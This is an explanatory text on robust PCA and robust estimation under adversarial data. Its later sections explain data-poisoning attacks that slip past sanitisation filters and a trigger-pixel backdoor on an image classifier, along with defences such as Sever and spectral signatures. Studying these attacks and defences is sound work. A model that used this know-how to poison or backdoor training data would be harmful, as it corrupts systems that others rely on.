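### The best attack on ordinary PCA

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2019) solves the corresponding problem for ordinary PCA. The attacker sees the whole data table and may change every cell, but the square root of the sum of squared changes may not exceed η. The attacker tries to maximize the largest angle between the original subspace of the k leading components and the new one.

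The answer depends only on η and two singular values of the table. In a centred table with n observations, the singular value σₖ is √n times the standard deviation along component k. The attacker can turn the subspace by 90 degrees as soon as

η ≥ (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)/√2.

The attacker reduces the spread along component k and increases the spread along component k + 1 by the same amount until the two are equal. Any further change in the same direction makes PCA keep component k + 1 instead of component k. How much he needs to change depends only on the gap between these two spreads, which lies at the edge of the normal subspace.

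Suppose 100 readings have standard deviations of 2 and 1 along the two axes, and PCA keeps one component. The singular values are 20 and 10, so the attacker needs a total change of about 7.1 to turn the component, or a root-mean-square change of 0.71 per reading. In the earlier example with the same variances, a single distant reading had to lie about 17.3 units from the centre to do this. Spreading the change over all the readings requires a smaller total change and leaves no obvious outlier.

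Below that budget, the damage grows gradually. In this example, using half the budget turns the component by 16 degrees, and using 90% turns it by 33 degrees. The angle approaches 45 degrees just short of the full budget, then jumps to 90 degrees at the full budget.

An attacker may be limited to one pattern of changes, scaled up or down for each observation. Li and colleagues call this a rank-one attack, and altering or adding a single observation is one example. To turn the subspace by 90 degrees, this attacker needs a budget equal to the full difference σₖ − σₖ₊₁, about 41% more than without the restriction.

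Li and colleagues tested both attacks on measurements of 60 gasoline samples at 401 wavelengths. They used four principal components to predict octane rating, fitting the model on 80% of the samples and testing it on the rest. The predictions got worse as the budget grew, and the attack without the rank-one restriction did more harm. Its effect increased sharply at the budget that the formula predicts, where the fourth and fifth components change places.

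The formula does not apply to median-based PCA, which Li and colleagues did not study. Many small changes move the MAD along a single direction more easily than they move the standard deviation, but the search compares all directions, and an attacker who lowers the MAD along one axis may leave it almost unchanged a few degrees away.

### What holds the attacker back

The defender's best protection is to keep the attacker's share of the readings small. An attacker who controls 1% of them can move the median by only about 0.01 standard deviations and the MAD by about 1%. He can swap two components only if their true spreads are within about 2% of each other. That swap does no harm if the defender keeps both components in the normal subspace, because they still span the same plane.

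A small share of attackers does not guarantee a small share of altered readings, however, as the chaff on Abilene showed.

The attacker also needs to control whole readings. To swap the components, he has to hold his readings at the centre of the main pattern while the genuine ones vary around it. On a network, every reading consists mostly of other people's traffic, and he can only add to it, so he cannot bring a reading back to the centre when traffic is above its usual level. This may partly explain why ANTIDOTE did fairly well in Nelson's tests.

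How far an attacker can move the estimator also depends on what he knows. In simulations on small tables, Li and colleagues found that their best attacks turned the subspace more than any of 100,000 random changes of the same total size. An attacker on median-based PCA would need to know the directions and spreads of the genuine data to place his readings at the right distance. If he estimates these from last week's traffic and the traffic has since changed, he may place his readings too far out and turn the component much less.

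The operator can measure the gap in spread between successive components before choosing how many to keep. If the fourth component's spread is only 1.2 times the fifth's, making 10% of the readings false can be enough to swap the two, so a normal subspace that ends at a larger gap is safer. A large gap can also make the false readings easier to detect. With a spread ratio of 10 and 20% false readings, the clusters that cause the largest turn lie about four standard deviations from the genuine data along the y-axis. An operator with a trusted sample of earlier traffic could recognise them. With only 1% false readings, the clusters lie about 1.4 standard deviations away and look ordinary.

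## What goes wrong with medians in many dimensions, and what works better?

A median that is slightly wrong in each dimension can be far wrong overall when there are many dimensions. For a fixed share of false data, the error of the usual multivariate medians can grow with the square root of the number of dimensions. If the false points lie at ordinary distances from the centre, these medians can do worse than the mean. Newer methods avoid this growth by looking for directions in which the data vary more than expected and removing the points that cause the extra variation.

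### How small errors add up

Suppose the genuine data have d independent variables, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If false points shift the median of every variable by b, the coordinate-wise median moves by √(b² + … + b²) = b√d. With 10% false data, b can reach 0.14, as in the one-dimensional case. The total shift is about 1 for the 49 links of the Sprint network and 14 for 10,000 variables. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues describe this as an error of order ε√d, where ε is the fraction of false data, in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016).

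The attacker doesn't need extreme values to do this. Suppose there are 10,000 variables and the attacker places 10% of the points at +1 in every variable. A value of 1 is ordinary in any single variable. These false points lie √10,000 = 100 units from the centre. Nearly all genuine points lie between 98 and 102 units away, because their squared distance is a sum of 10,000 squared values that average 1. A test based on distance would therefore not flag the false points, but they move the mean by 10 units and the coordinate-wise median by 14.

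The spatial median, which median-based PCA usually takes as its centre, moves by 11.2. All points pull on it with equal force, but in many dimensions the genuine points' pulls mostly cancel. Once the estimate has moved a distance t towards the false points, a typical genuine point lies almost at right angles to that movement, so only a fraction t/√(10,000 + t²) of its force pulls the estimate back. The forces balance when 0.9t/√(10,000 + t²) = 0.1, which gives t ≈ 11.2. Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) prove in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that the worst-case error of the spatial median is at least a constant times ε√d.

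The table compares these estimates in a very large sample. In the last column, the attacker has moved his points a hundred times further out.

| Estimate of the centre | Error with false points at +1 in every variable | Error with false points at +100 in every variable |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1,000 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14 | 14 |
| Spatial median | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Unlike the mean, both medians limit the damage from distant points, but those points are also the easiest to remove with other methods. Against points hidden at ordinary distances, the medians do slightly worse than the mean here.

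An operator might notice that the false points are all identical. The attacker can avoid this by centring them at 0.5 and scattering them with variance 0.75 in every variable. Their typical distance from the centre is still 100, and they move the mean by 5 and the coordinate-wise median by 5.5.

### The Tukey median

The Tukey median avoids this growth in error. A half-space is all the space on one side of a flat boundary. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data in any half-space that contains it, and the Tukey median is the point with the greatest depth. In one dimension, this is the ordinary median.

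A short calculation shows why the number of dimensions doesn't matter. Suppose 10% of the data is false. Every half-space that contains the true centre holds at least half of the genuine data, so the true centre has a depth of at least 0.45. Now take a point at distance t from the true centre and the half-space that starts there and faces away from the centre. Genuine points in this half-space make up 0.9Φ(−t) of all the data, where Φ(−t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below −t, and false points make up at most 0.1. The total falls below 0.45 once t exceeds 0.28. In a very large sample, the Tukey median therefore lies within 0.28 of the true centre, whether there are two variables or 10,000.

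The deepest point is hard to find. Computing the depth of even one candidate directly requires checking every way a flat boundary through it can divide the data. For 100 points, there are at most 200 ways in two dimensions, but up to about 3.8 trillion in ten. Faster methods exist, but Diakonikolas and colleagues report that even the best known algorithms take time exponential in the dimension d.

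For decades, statisticians had to choose between estimators that were easy to compute and estimators that stayed accurate in many dimensions. Li (2018) notes in *Principled approaches to robust machine learning and beyond* that more than sixty years of research had produced no efficient robust algorithm for some of the most basic high-dimensional problems.

### Filtering by excess variance

The false points in the example look ordinary in each variable on its own, but they stand out along the diagonal direction that weights all variables equally. In that projection, the genuine points have a standard deviation of 1 and the false points all lie at 100. It is hard to find this direction among infinitely many.

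A large shift in the mean can be detected from the variance. False points that make up a small share ε of the data can only move the mean far if they lie much further out in the same direction, which increases the variance in that direction. If they move the mean by s, they must lie about s/ε away on average, which adds at least about ε(s/ε)² = s²/ε to the variance. In the example, the variance is about 901 along the diagonal, but 0.9 in every direction perpendicular to it.

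Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called a filter. Its basic version assumes that the genuine data are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in every direction. The steps are:

1. Remove points that are obviously too far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
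4. Otherwise, project the points onto that direction. Find a distance from the mean beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would allow.
5. Remove the points beyond that distance and return to step 2.

Step 3 is an ordinary PCA, so the filter uses PCA's sensitivity to outliers to find them. In the example, the first PCA finds the diagonal. The mean has moved 10 units along it, so the false points are 90 units from the mean and the genuine ones about 10. The cutoff in step 4 must allow for this shift. With the paper's formula, a cutoff of about 32 units meets the condition. It removes every false point and almost no genuine ones, so the next round finds a variance close to 1 in every direction and returns an accurate mean.

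A cleverer attacker may spread points over many directions, so one round removes only some of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that every round still brings the data closer to the original genuine sample. The number of rounds needed is at most proportional to d, apart from logarithmic factors.

A second algorithm reduces the weight of suspicious points instead of removing them. It looks for weights that bring the weighted variance close to 1 in every direction without giving any point much more than an equal share of the total weight. It sometimes needs slightly less data than the filter, but it is slower.

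### What the filter guarantees

With high probability, the filter's error is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), which doesn't depend on d. When the filter stops, the excess variance is at most of order ε log(1/ε). A shift of s would add about s²/ε to the variance, so s can be at most of order ε√log(1/ε). This bound holds under the strong contamination model.

No method can do much better, because an error of order ε is unavoidable even with a single variable. The filter's rate is higher than this by a factor of √log(1/ε), which is 1.5 at ε = 10% and 2.1 at 1%. One reason for the gap is that an attacker can delete genuine points, which leaves nothing for the filter to remove. Deleting the highest 10% of the values along one direction, for example, moves the mean of the rest by 0.195. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite later work with evidence that efficient algorithms cannot improve on the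 filter's rate by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee depends on the genuine sample meeting four conditions:

- No genuine point lies much more than √d from the true mean.
- In every direction, the share of points beyond any cutoff is close to that of a normal distribution.
- The sample mean lies within ε of the true mean.
- The variance in every direction is within ε of 1.

A large enough sample from the assumed normal distribution meets these conditions with high probability. The required size is of order d/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 variables and ε = 10%, this is a million observations. In a smaller sample, chance alone can produce high variance in some directions. Even in a clean sample of a million, the largest variance in any direction would be about 1.21.

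The data need not be normal. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) extends the filter to any distribution whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, with an error of at most a constant times σ√ε. This guarantee is weaker than the one for normal data, because an attacker can add more variance undetected when the analyst knows only an upper limit on the true variance. At ε = 1% and σ = 1, √ε is 0.1, whereas the corresponding term for normal data, ε√log(1/ε), is about 0.02. Both figures leave out the constants, which can differ.

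Lai and colleagues independently developed a different algorithm with a similar result. It first removes or downweights distant points, then uses PCA to split the space into two halves, one with the directions of largest variance and the other with the directions of smallest variance. False points cannot have moved the mean far in the low-variance half, so the algorithm accepts the mean there. It then repeats these steps on the high-variance half until only one dimension is left, where it takes the median. With 10,000 variables, this takes about 14 rounds.

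For normal data with the same variance in every direction, the error is of order ε√log d. When d is 10,000, √log d is about 3, while √d is 100. The method also works for distributions with bounded fourth moments, which can have much heavier tails than a normal distribution. The error then grows as ε^(3/4) instead of ε, and Lai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that power.

### When the variance itself is unknown

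To use the basic filter, the analyst must know how much the genuine data should vary, which is what PCA is meant to find out. A direction may have high variance because it is a genuine principal component or because an attacker corrupted the data, and the analyst cannot tell which from the variance alone.

The average fourth power of the data can help distinguish them. For a normal distribution with a mean of zero, it is three times the square of the variance. Suppose the genuine values along one direction have a variance of 1, and an attacker places 5% of all values at +10 and 5% at −10. The variance rises to 10.9. A normal distribution with that variance would have an average fourth power of about 356, but the average here is about 1,003. The excess shows that a few extreme values produce much of the variance.

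Diakonikolas and colleagues use this in a filter for the covariance matrix. They rescale the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction, then look for a quadratic function of the variables that varies more than it would for normally distributed data. They remove points with extreme values of that function and repeat. If the mean is also unknown, they first take differences between pairs of observations, which cancels the mean but can double the share of false data. For normal data, the resulting covariance matrix has an error of at most order ε log(1/ε) relative to the true variances, regardless of the number of variables.

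This takes much more data than estimating a mean, because the number of observations needed grows as d²/ε² instead of d/ε². For the 49 links of the Sprint network and ε = 10%, d²/ε² is about 240,000, even without the constants and logarithmic factors. At one reading every ten minutes, collecting that many would take more than four and a half years, and traffic patterns would change in the meantime.

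The method also depends on how the genuine data are distributed. Rare but genuine bursts, such as the scheduled backups in the earlier example, produce the same kind of excess as an attack, so a filter based on fourth powers would probably remove them.

### PCA with as many variables as observations

Error that grows with dimension affects median-based PCA mainly through its estimate of the centre. The MAD is less of a problem because the method always applies it to a one-dimensional projection. With unlimited data, false points can distort the MAD along any given direction no more than they could with a single variable. However, finding the direction with the largest MAD gets harder as dimension grows, and the MADs become unreliable when there are few observations per variable.

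Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2010), in *Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data*, study the case where there are about as many variables as observations, as in genetic or image data. In their model, each genuine observation is the sum of a signal, which varies along a few directions, and noise with a variance of 1 in every variable. The goal is to find the directions of the signal.

In this setting, the noise in each observation can be much larger than the signal. Suppose there are 10,000 variables and the signal lies along a single direction, with a standard deviation of 10. A typical observation then has a signal of about 10 units and noise of about 100, so it points about 84 degrees away from the signal. Croux and Ruiz-Gazen's shortcut, which tries only the directions from the centre through each observation, fails here because, as Xu and colleagues point out, nearly all of those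 directions are almost perpendicular to the right one. Searching over all directions doesn't work either, because the number of local maxima grows so fast that hill climbing from random starting points is very unlikely to find a good one.

Outlier scores can also point to the wrong observations. Suppose an attacker places 10% of the observations at one point, 40 units from the centre in a direction perpendicular to the signal. The variance is about 145 in that direction and 91 in the signal's direction, so ordinary PCA chooses the attacker's direction. But the false observations are closer to the centre than the genuine ones, which lie about 100 units away.

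A common score, the Stahel–Donoho outlyingness, measures how many MADs a point lies from the median in the direction where that number is largest. The false points lie about 52 MADs out in their own direction, while each genuine point lies about 150 MADs out in the direction of its own noise, where the other points vary little. Removing the points with the highest scores would therefore remove genuine points first. ROBPCA uses this score to select points, and Xu and colleagues found in simulations that methods of this kind can do worse than ordinary PCA.

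Their alternative, HR-PCA, works in three steps:

1. Apply ordinary PCA and keep the resulting subspace as a candidate.
2. Remove data by a random procedure and repeat step 1.
3. Compare all the candidates with a robust one-dimensional measure of variance, and choose the best.

Because the removal is random, at least one candidate is close to the best subspace with high probability. Like median-based PCA, the method evaluates directions using a robust measure of spread, but it evaluates only the few candidates that ordinary PCA produces.

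Xu and colleagues measure success by the expressed variance, the share of the signal's variance that the chosen directions capture. With one component, this is the squared cosine of the angle between the true direction and the estimate, so an estimate that is off by 30 degrees captures 75% of that variance. They prove a lower bound on the expressed variance that holds for any false observations, as long as these make up less than half the data. In the limit of large samples, the estimated subspace approaches the true one as the share of false data tends to zero.

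These results apply when the number of variables and the number of observations grow together and the signal grows too, though it may grow much more slowly than the noise. The signal must have light tails and the same distribution in every direction before the model stretches it. With heavier tails, genuine extreme observations are harder to tell from false ones, and the guaranteed share is smaller.

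### Finding one direction without the whole covariance matrix

An analyst who wants only the first component doesn't need to estimate every variance and covariance accurately. Jambulapati, Li and Tian (2020), in *Robust Sub-Gaussian Principal Component Analysis and Width-Independent Schatten Packing*, therefore look only for a unit vector along which the variance of the genuine data is at least 1 − γ times the largest variance in any direction, for some small γ. They assume that the data are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values in every direction are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.

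Such a vector captures nearly as much variance as the true first component, but it may point in a different direction. If γ is 10% and the two largest variances are 4 and 1, the vector can be up to 21 degrees from the first component. If the variances are 1.05 and 1, it can be perpendicular to it. This difference in direction hardly matters for compressing data, since the two directions are almost equally useful, but it can matter a great deal for a residual detector with a one-dimensional normal subspace.

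Speed is another obstacle in large datasets. Earlier efficient algorithms for this problem either had running times that grew faster than the dataset or made larger errors than necessary, according to *Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023). The paper's algorithm also finds a direction with close to the largest variance. Its error is nearly the smallest possible, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the dataset.

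They also developed a version that reads the data only once and uses memory nearly proportional to the number of variables. With 10,000 variables, the covariance matrix has about 50 million distinct entries, whereas a single direction has 10,000. A network monitor could use such a method on data that is too large to store.

### Tests on simulated data

The theory does not determine how large the filter's constants are, and at first they were a serious problem in practice. Diakonikolas and colleagues found in 2017 that a direct implementation often removed no outliers because its cutoffs were too conservative. They adjusted the cutoff until the filter removed between half and one and a half times the expected share of false data, and they measured distances along the suspicious direction from the median instead of the mean. The median works well there because the projected data have only one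 dimension.

In the first test, they estimated the mean of normally distributed data with 100 to 400 variables. False points made up 10% of the observations. They used 1,000 observations per variable, so 400,000 in the largest case. The genuine data had a mean of 1 in every variable. Half of the false points had random values of 0 or 1, and the other half were 0 in all but the first two variables. They chose the false points so that no simple test on individual points would remove them.

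With this design, the false points move the ordinary mean by about 0.8 for 100 variables and 1.5 for 400, while chance alone causes an error of about 0.03. Errors grew with the number of variables for the ordinary mean, the spatial median, a method that removes distant points, and a method that fits many small random subsets. The filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the genuine points alone, and the error of Lai and colleagues' algorithm was slightly larger.

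The second test estimated a covariance matrix from data with 10 to 100 variables, in which 5% of the observations were false. In one version, the genuine data had a variance of 1 in every direction and all the false points lay at the centre, where no distance test would find them. In the other, the genuine data had a much larger variance in one direction than in the rest, and the false points had a large variance in a different direction.

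For the larger numbers of variables, the filter's error exceeded that of the genuine points alone by only about 0.0001 in both versions, compared with between 0.1 and 2 for Lai and colleagues' algorithm. But these figures leave out the error due to chance, which was about 0.7 on the same scale with 100 variables and 20,000 observations, even without any false data.

The researchers ran all the tests on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, which limited the covariance test to 100 variables. The filter works with products of four variables at a time, so a full table of these products has 100 million entries for 100 variables and would have 256 times as many for 400.

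### A genetic map of Europe

The last test used real data from a genetic study by Novembre and colleagues (2008), which applied PCA to the DNA of 1,387 Europeans and plotted each person by the first two components. The plot looked like a map of Europe, with people from neighbouring countries close together.

Diakonikolas and colleagues took a version of these data with 20 variables, rotated it randomly and added false points. Ordinary PCA no longer showed the map of Europe, and removing distant points before the analysis didn't help. After they applied the covariance filter, the first two components again showed a recognisable map.

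They compared the filter with several other methods, including principal component pursuit and outlier pursuit. Only the algorithm of Lai and colleagues also produced a recognisable map, though it was slightly more distorted. The comparison was not entirely equal, because the standard solvers for the two pursuit methods were too slow for the full dataset and ran on a small sample instead. A faster version of principal component pursuit ran on all the data and still failed, but that method assumes scattered bad cells, and here whole observations were false. They did not test median-based PCA.

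The researchers judged the maps by eye because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The test therefore shows that filtering can preserve a pattern that false data would otherwise hide, but it doesn't measure how accurately filtering recovers the principal directions.

The filter also removed some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset came from Turkey, so they looked like outliers in a mostly Western European sample.

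## Do robust filters keep poisoned examples out of a classifier's training set?

Filters remove poisoned examples that look unusual, but an attacker who knows the filter can choose examples that pass it. In tests on two text datasets, 3% poisoned data got past five common filters and raised a classifier's error from 3% to 24% on one dataset and from 12% to 29% on the other. Newer defences reduce this damage. Backdoors are harder to stop because they change a model's behaviour only on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Very few poisoned examples can plant one.

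### Five ways to score an example

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A linear classifier multiplies each feature, such as a word count, by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and chooses the label from the sign of s. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average loss, a penalty for examples that the classifier gets wrong or barely right. A support vector machine, a common linear classifier, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ys), where y is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. This loss has no upper limit, so a single distant example can change the weights a lot, much as a distant point changes the directions in ordinary PCA.

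Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. The defender gives every example a score and drops those with the highest scores. Five common filters use these scores:

- **Centre filter:** the distance from the mean of the example's class.
- **Slab filter:** the distance from the class mean along the line that joins the two class means.
- **Loss filter:** the example's loss under a model trained on all the data.
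- **Subspace filter:** the length of the residual outside the leading principal components, as in the network detector of Lakhina and colleagues.
- **Nearest-neighbour filter:** the distance to the fifth-nearest example.

In many dimensions, the slab filter can detect shifts that the centre filter is likely to miss. Suppose genuine examples lie about 100 units from their class mean. If the attacker moves one of them 10 units towards the other class, at right angles to its offset from the mean, its distance from the mean rises only to 100.5. Its distance along the line between the two class means rises from 0 to 10, which is much easier to detect.

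### Bounding the damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how much harm any attack could do to a classifier protected by the centre and slab filters. They assumed the attacker knows the clean training data and the defender's algorithm. The attacker adds poisoned examples equal in number to a fraction ε of the clean data, but cannot change or delete clean examples.

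The calculation starts from the fact that a loss is never negative, so the total loss on clean and poisoned data together is at least the loss on the clean data alone. For any choice of weights θ, the worst the attacker can do to that total is to place all his examples at the accepted point with the highest loss. This gives the quantity

U(θ) = (average loss on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of any point that the filter accepts).

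The lowest value of U over all θ is an upper bound on the trained classifier's average clean loss. For example, if some θ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on any point the filter accepts, then 30% poison cannot push the trained classifier's average clean loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.09.

The algorithm finds the lowest value by repeatedly picking the accepted point with the highest loss and adjusting the weights to fit it better. The points it picks also form an attack, so researchers can compare the bound with damage that an attacker could actually cause. The bound assumes that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that the filter removes little useful clean data. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks trained from scratch.

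Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filters the true class means, which no real defender knows. On two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, only 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. They attribute the difference to the number of features. IMDB has 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant to the label, so an attacker has far more room to change a review without the filters rejecting it.

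### When the filter's centre is poisoned too

A real defender has to estimate the class means from data that may contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore also tested a setting where the attacker can influence these means. With up to 5% poison, they could still certify that two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish, were safe. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

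The poison changes the direction in which the slab filter measures distance. Suppose two equally large classes have true centres at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the attacker adds 30% poison at (−2, 5.2) with the label of the first class. Along the line between the true centres, these points lie 4 units from the centre of the first class. But they make up 37.5% of the examples with that label, so they pull its mean to about (0.5, 1.9). This tilts the line between the means by 38 degrees. Along the new line, the poisoned points are at a distance of about zero from the mean of the first class, so the slab filter keeps them.

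With 3% poison, the attacker would have to place the points at a height of 16.3 to get the same result, and the centre filter is more likely to remove points at that height. This explains why a small share of poison did so little harm to the image datasets.

A median would make the filter harder to mislead, though Steinhardt and colleagues did not test one. If each feature in the example has a standard deviation of 1, the 30% poison moves the coordinate-wise median of the first class only to about (1.2, 0.8). The poisoned points then lie 1.9 units from it along the new line, compared with the true distance of 4. To reduce the 1.9 to zero, the attacker would have to raise the points to a height of about 12.7.

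### Attacks that pass all five filters

A filter with an accurate centre still accepts some harmful points, as the IMDB result shows. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) studied how much damage an attacker could do against all five filters. Their attacker adds 3% poison and knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The defender uses one of the filters to drop 5% of each class, then trains a support vector machine on the rest. Because the attacker may not know which filter the defender will choose, the researchers judged each attack by its result against the filter that resisted it best.

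The table gives the highest error that any of their three attacks achieved.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so a defender who had tested only those would have concluded that the filters worked. Nelson's results for ANTIDOTE, the median-based network monitor, could be misleading in the same way, because nobody had designed an attack against it.

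The attacks exploit two different weaknesses. The nearest-neighbour, subspace and loss filters are sensitive to small groups of points, so the attacker gathers his poison into tight clusters:

- Each point in a cluster of six or more has five close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter accepts it, however far the cluster lies from the genuine data.
- A cluster can pull a principal component towards itself, which shortens its own residual.
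- A model can reduce its total loss more by fitting a cluster than by fitting one isolated point, so the clustered points tend to end up with a low loss.

The effect on the subspace filter arises because PCA maximises a sum of squares. Suppose there are 1,000 genuine examples, the weakest component that the filter keeps has a variance of 1, and the genuine data do not vary in the attacker's direction. A single poisoned point replaces that component only if its distance from the centre exceeds √1,000, or about 32. With 30 poisoned points in the same place, the distance only needs to exceed √(1,000/30), or about 5.8. Once the cluster replaces the component, its points have no residual.

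Koh and colleagues prove that an attacker can do as much damage to a support vector machine with two classes by clustering his poisoned points as by placing each one separately. Copies of just two points, one for each label, can produce any weights that many different poisoned points can. The proof assumes that the filter's accepted region is fixed and has no dents or holes. Removing exact duplicates would not help the defender much, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

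The centre and slab filters do not have this weakness, because 3% poison barely moves the class means. Against them, the attacker looks for the most harmful points within the filter's limits, all of which the filter accepts. Filtering still limits the damage. Koh and colleagues found the centre filter essential, because without it the attacker could change the model arbitrarily, but the subspace and nearest-neighbour filters added almost nothing.

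Koh and colleagues did not try a robust version of the subspace filter. A cluster of poisoned points making up 3% of the data could hardly raise the MAD in its own direction, so median-based PCA should be harder to tilt. But it would be a poor fit for these text datasets, because most words are absent from most emails, which makes the MAD zero for most single words.

Poisoning 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because practical methods minimise a substitute for the error rate, such as the hinge loss. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few poisoned examples can outweigh many clean ones. Koh and colleagues show that if the defender could directly minimise the share of misclassified examples, a fraction ε of poison could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training data, or about 3.1 percentage points here, but that minimisation is too hard in general. A bounded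 loss might be more robust than the hinge loss, but it is harder to minimise, and the attacker could try to steer the search towards a poor solution.

The attacker also benefits from knowing exactly how the defender trains. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training after one pass through the data, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, but the other four filters did no better than before.

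### Sever, trusted data and voting

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) looks for examples that change the model instead of examples that look unusual. It uses the gradient of each example's loss, a vector that measures how that loss responds to a small change in each weight. Poisoned examples can move the weights far only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. Sever therefore trains the model on all the data and applies the variance filter for high-dimensional means to these gradients. It then retrains on the remaining examples and filters again, repeating until the filter removes nothing more.

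On the Enron emails with 1% poison, Sever had an error of 7.4%, while other outlier filters had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. The error without poison was 3%. In a drug-design task with 10% poison, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, while the other filters had errors of 1.51 to 2.33. The error on clean data was 1.23.

Sever also has a guarantee that does not get worse with the number of features. It assumes that the gradients of the genuine examples have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, for all possible weights. With probability at least 90%, Sever then returns weights at which the average gradient on clean data is at most a constant times σ√ε, apart from the error of the training method. If the loss is convex, the average loss is then close to the lowest possible. A neural network with a small gradient may still be a poor model, because the small gradient shows only that small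 changes to the weights would not help much.

The Enron result is less reassuring than the comparison makes it seem, because 1% poison still more than doubled the error. Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested Sever against attacks in the style of Koh and colleagues, which targeted other filters. Koh and colleagues suggested attacking Sever directly to test its robustness further.

A second defence, which Koh and colleagues describe in two versions, compares new examples with data the defender trusts. Reject on Negative Impact, proposed by Nelson and colleagues in 2008, trains one model on the trusted data alone and another with one new example added, and rejects the example if the two models differ too much. Paudice and colleagues' detector measures the distance from each new example to its nearest neighbours in the trusted set only, so poisoned examples can no longer pass by being close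 to one another.

Trusted data can be expensive or impossible to collect, and a defender with a large amount of it could train on it and ignore the rest. Koh and colleagues left open whether a small amount is enough. A small set may not cover rare but genuine examples, which the filter would then reject. The defence also fails if the attacker gets poison into the trusted set, for instance with examples that look correct to a human reviewer. Testing examples one at a time can also miss a coordinated attack, because each of 750 poisoned reviews may change the model very little even if together they change it a lot.

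The time each example arrived can also help identify poison. Cretu and colleagues, who introduced data sanitisation to machine learning in 2008, assumed that an attack affects only short periods of a long training set. An attacker can evade this defence by spreading the poison over many weeks, as in the Boiling Frog attack.

Certified training aims for a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned examples look like. One approach divides the training data into separate groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. A fixed rule assigns every example to a group by its content, so each poisoned example affects only one classifier. If 80 of 100 classifiers label an email as spam, an attacker has to change at least 30 votes to produce a tie, so 29 poisoned examples cannot change the result. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*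 (2022) belongs to this line of work.

This defense trains each classifier on only a small part of the data. On IMDB, 3% poison amounts to 750 reviews. Even if all the classifiers agree, the defender needs more than 1,500 classifiers to guarantee a prediction against 750 poisoned reviews. Each classifier would then have only about 16 reviews to train on and would be unlikely to be accurate.

### Backdoors and spectral signatures

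All the attacks described so far try to raise the overall error, which a defender can notice by testing the model. A backdoor leaves the overall error almost unchanged. The attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger, such as a coloured pixel in one corner, and gives them a label he chooses. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label but behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

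Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, demonstrated a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one test, they added a single grey pixel to images of planes and labelled them as birds. With 250 poisoned images, the network classified around 90% of the test images with the pixel as birds. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 92 to 93%, the same as without poison.

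Distances between the images themselves do not reveal the poison, because one pixel hardly matters among so many. Inside the trained network, the difference is much larger. Each layer turns an image into a new list of numbers, called its representation. Because the trigger predicts the label so well, training tends to amplify it, and the poisoned images end up in a different region from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues use this in a five-step defence:

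1. Train the network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representations of its images from one of the last layers and subtract their mean.
3. Find the first principal component of these representations.
4. Score each image by its squared projection on that component, and remove the images with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.
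5. Train a new network on the remaining images.

Here, the defender expects the poisoned examples to lie far out along the first component, because they have rotated that component toward themselves. The network monitor, by contrast, raises an alarm when a measurement lies far outside the leading components.

The planes labelled as birds moved the mean of the bird representations by only 6.2, compared with the mean's length of 78.8, but they raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. Tran and colleagues call this trace in the variance a spectral signature. It separated the mislabelled planes from the real birds much more clearly than the length of the representations did. Removing the flagged examples and retraining the network brought the attack's success rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

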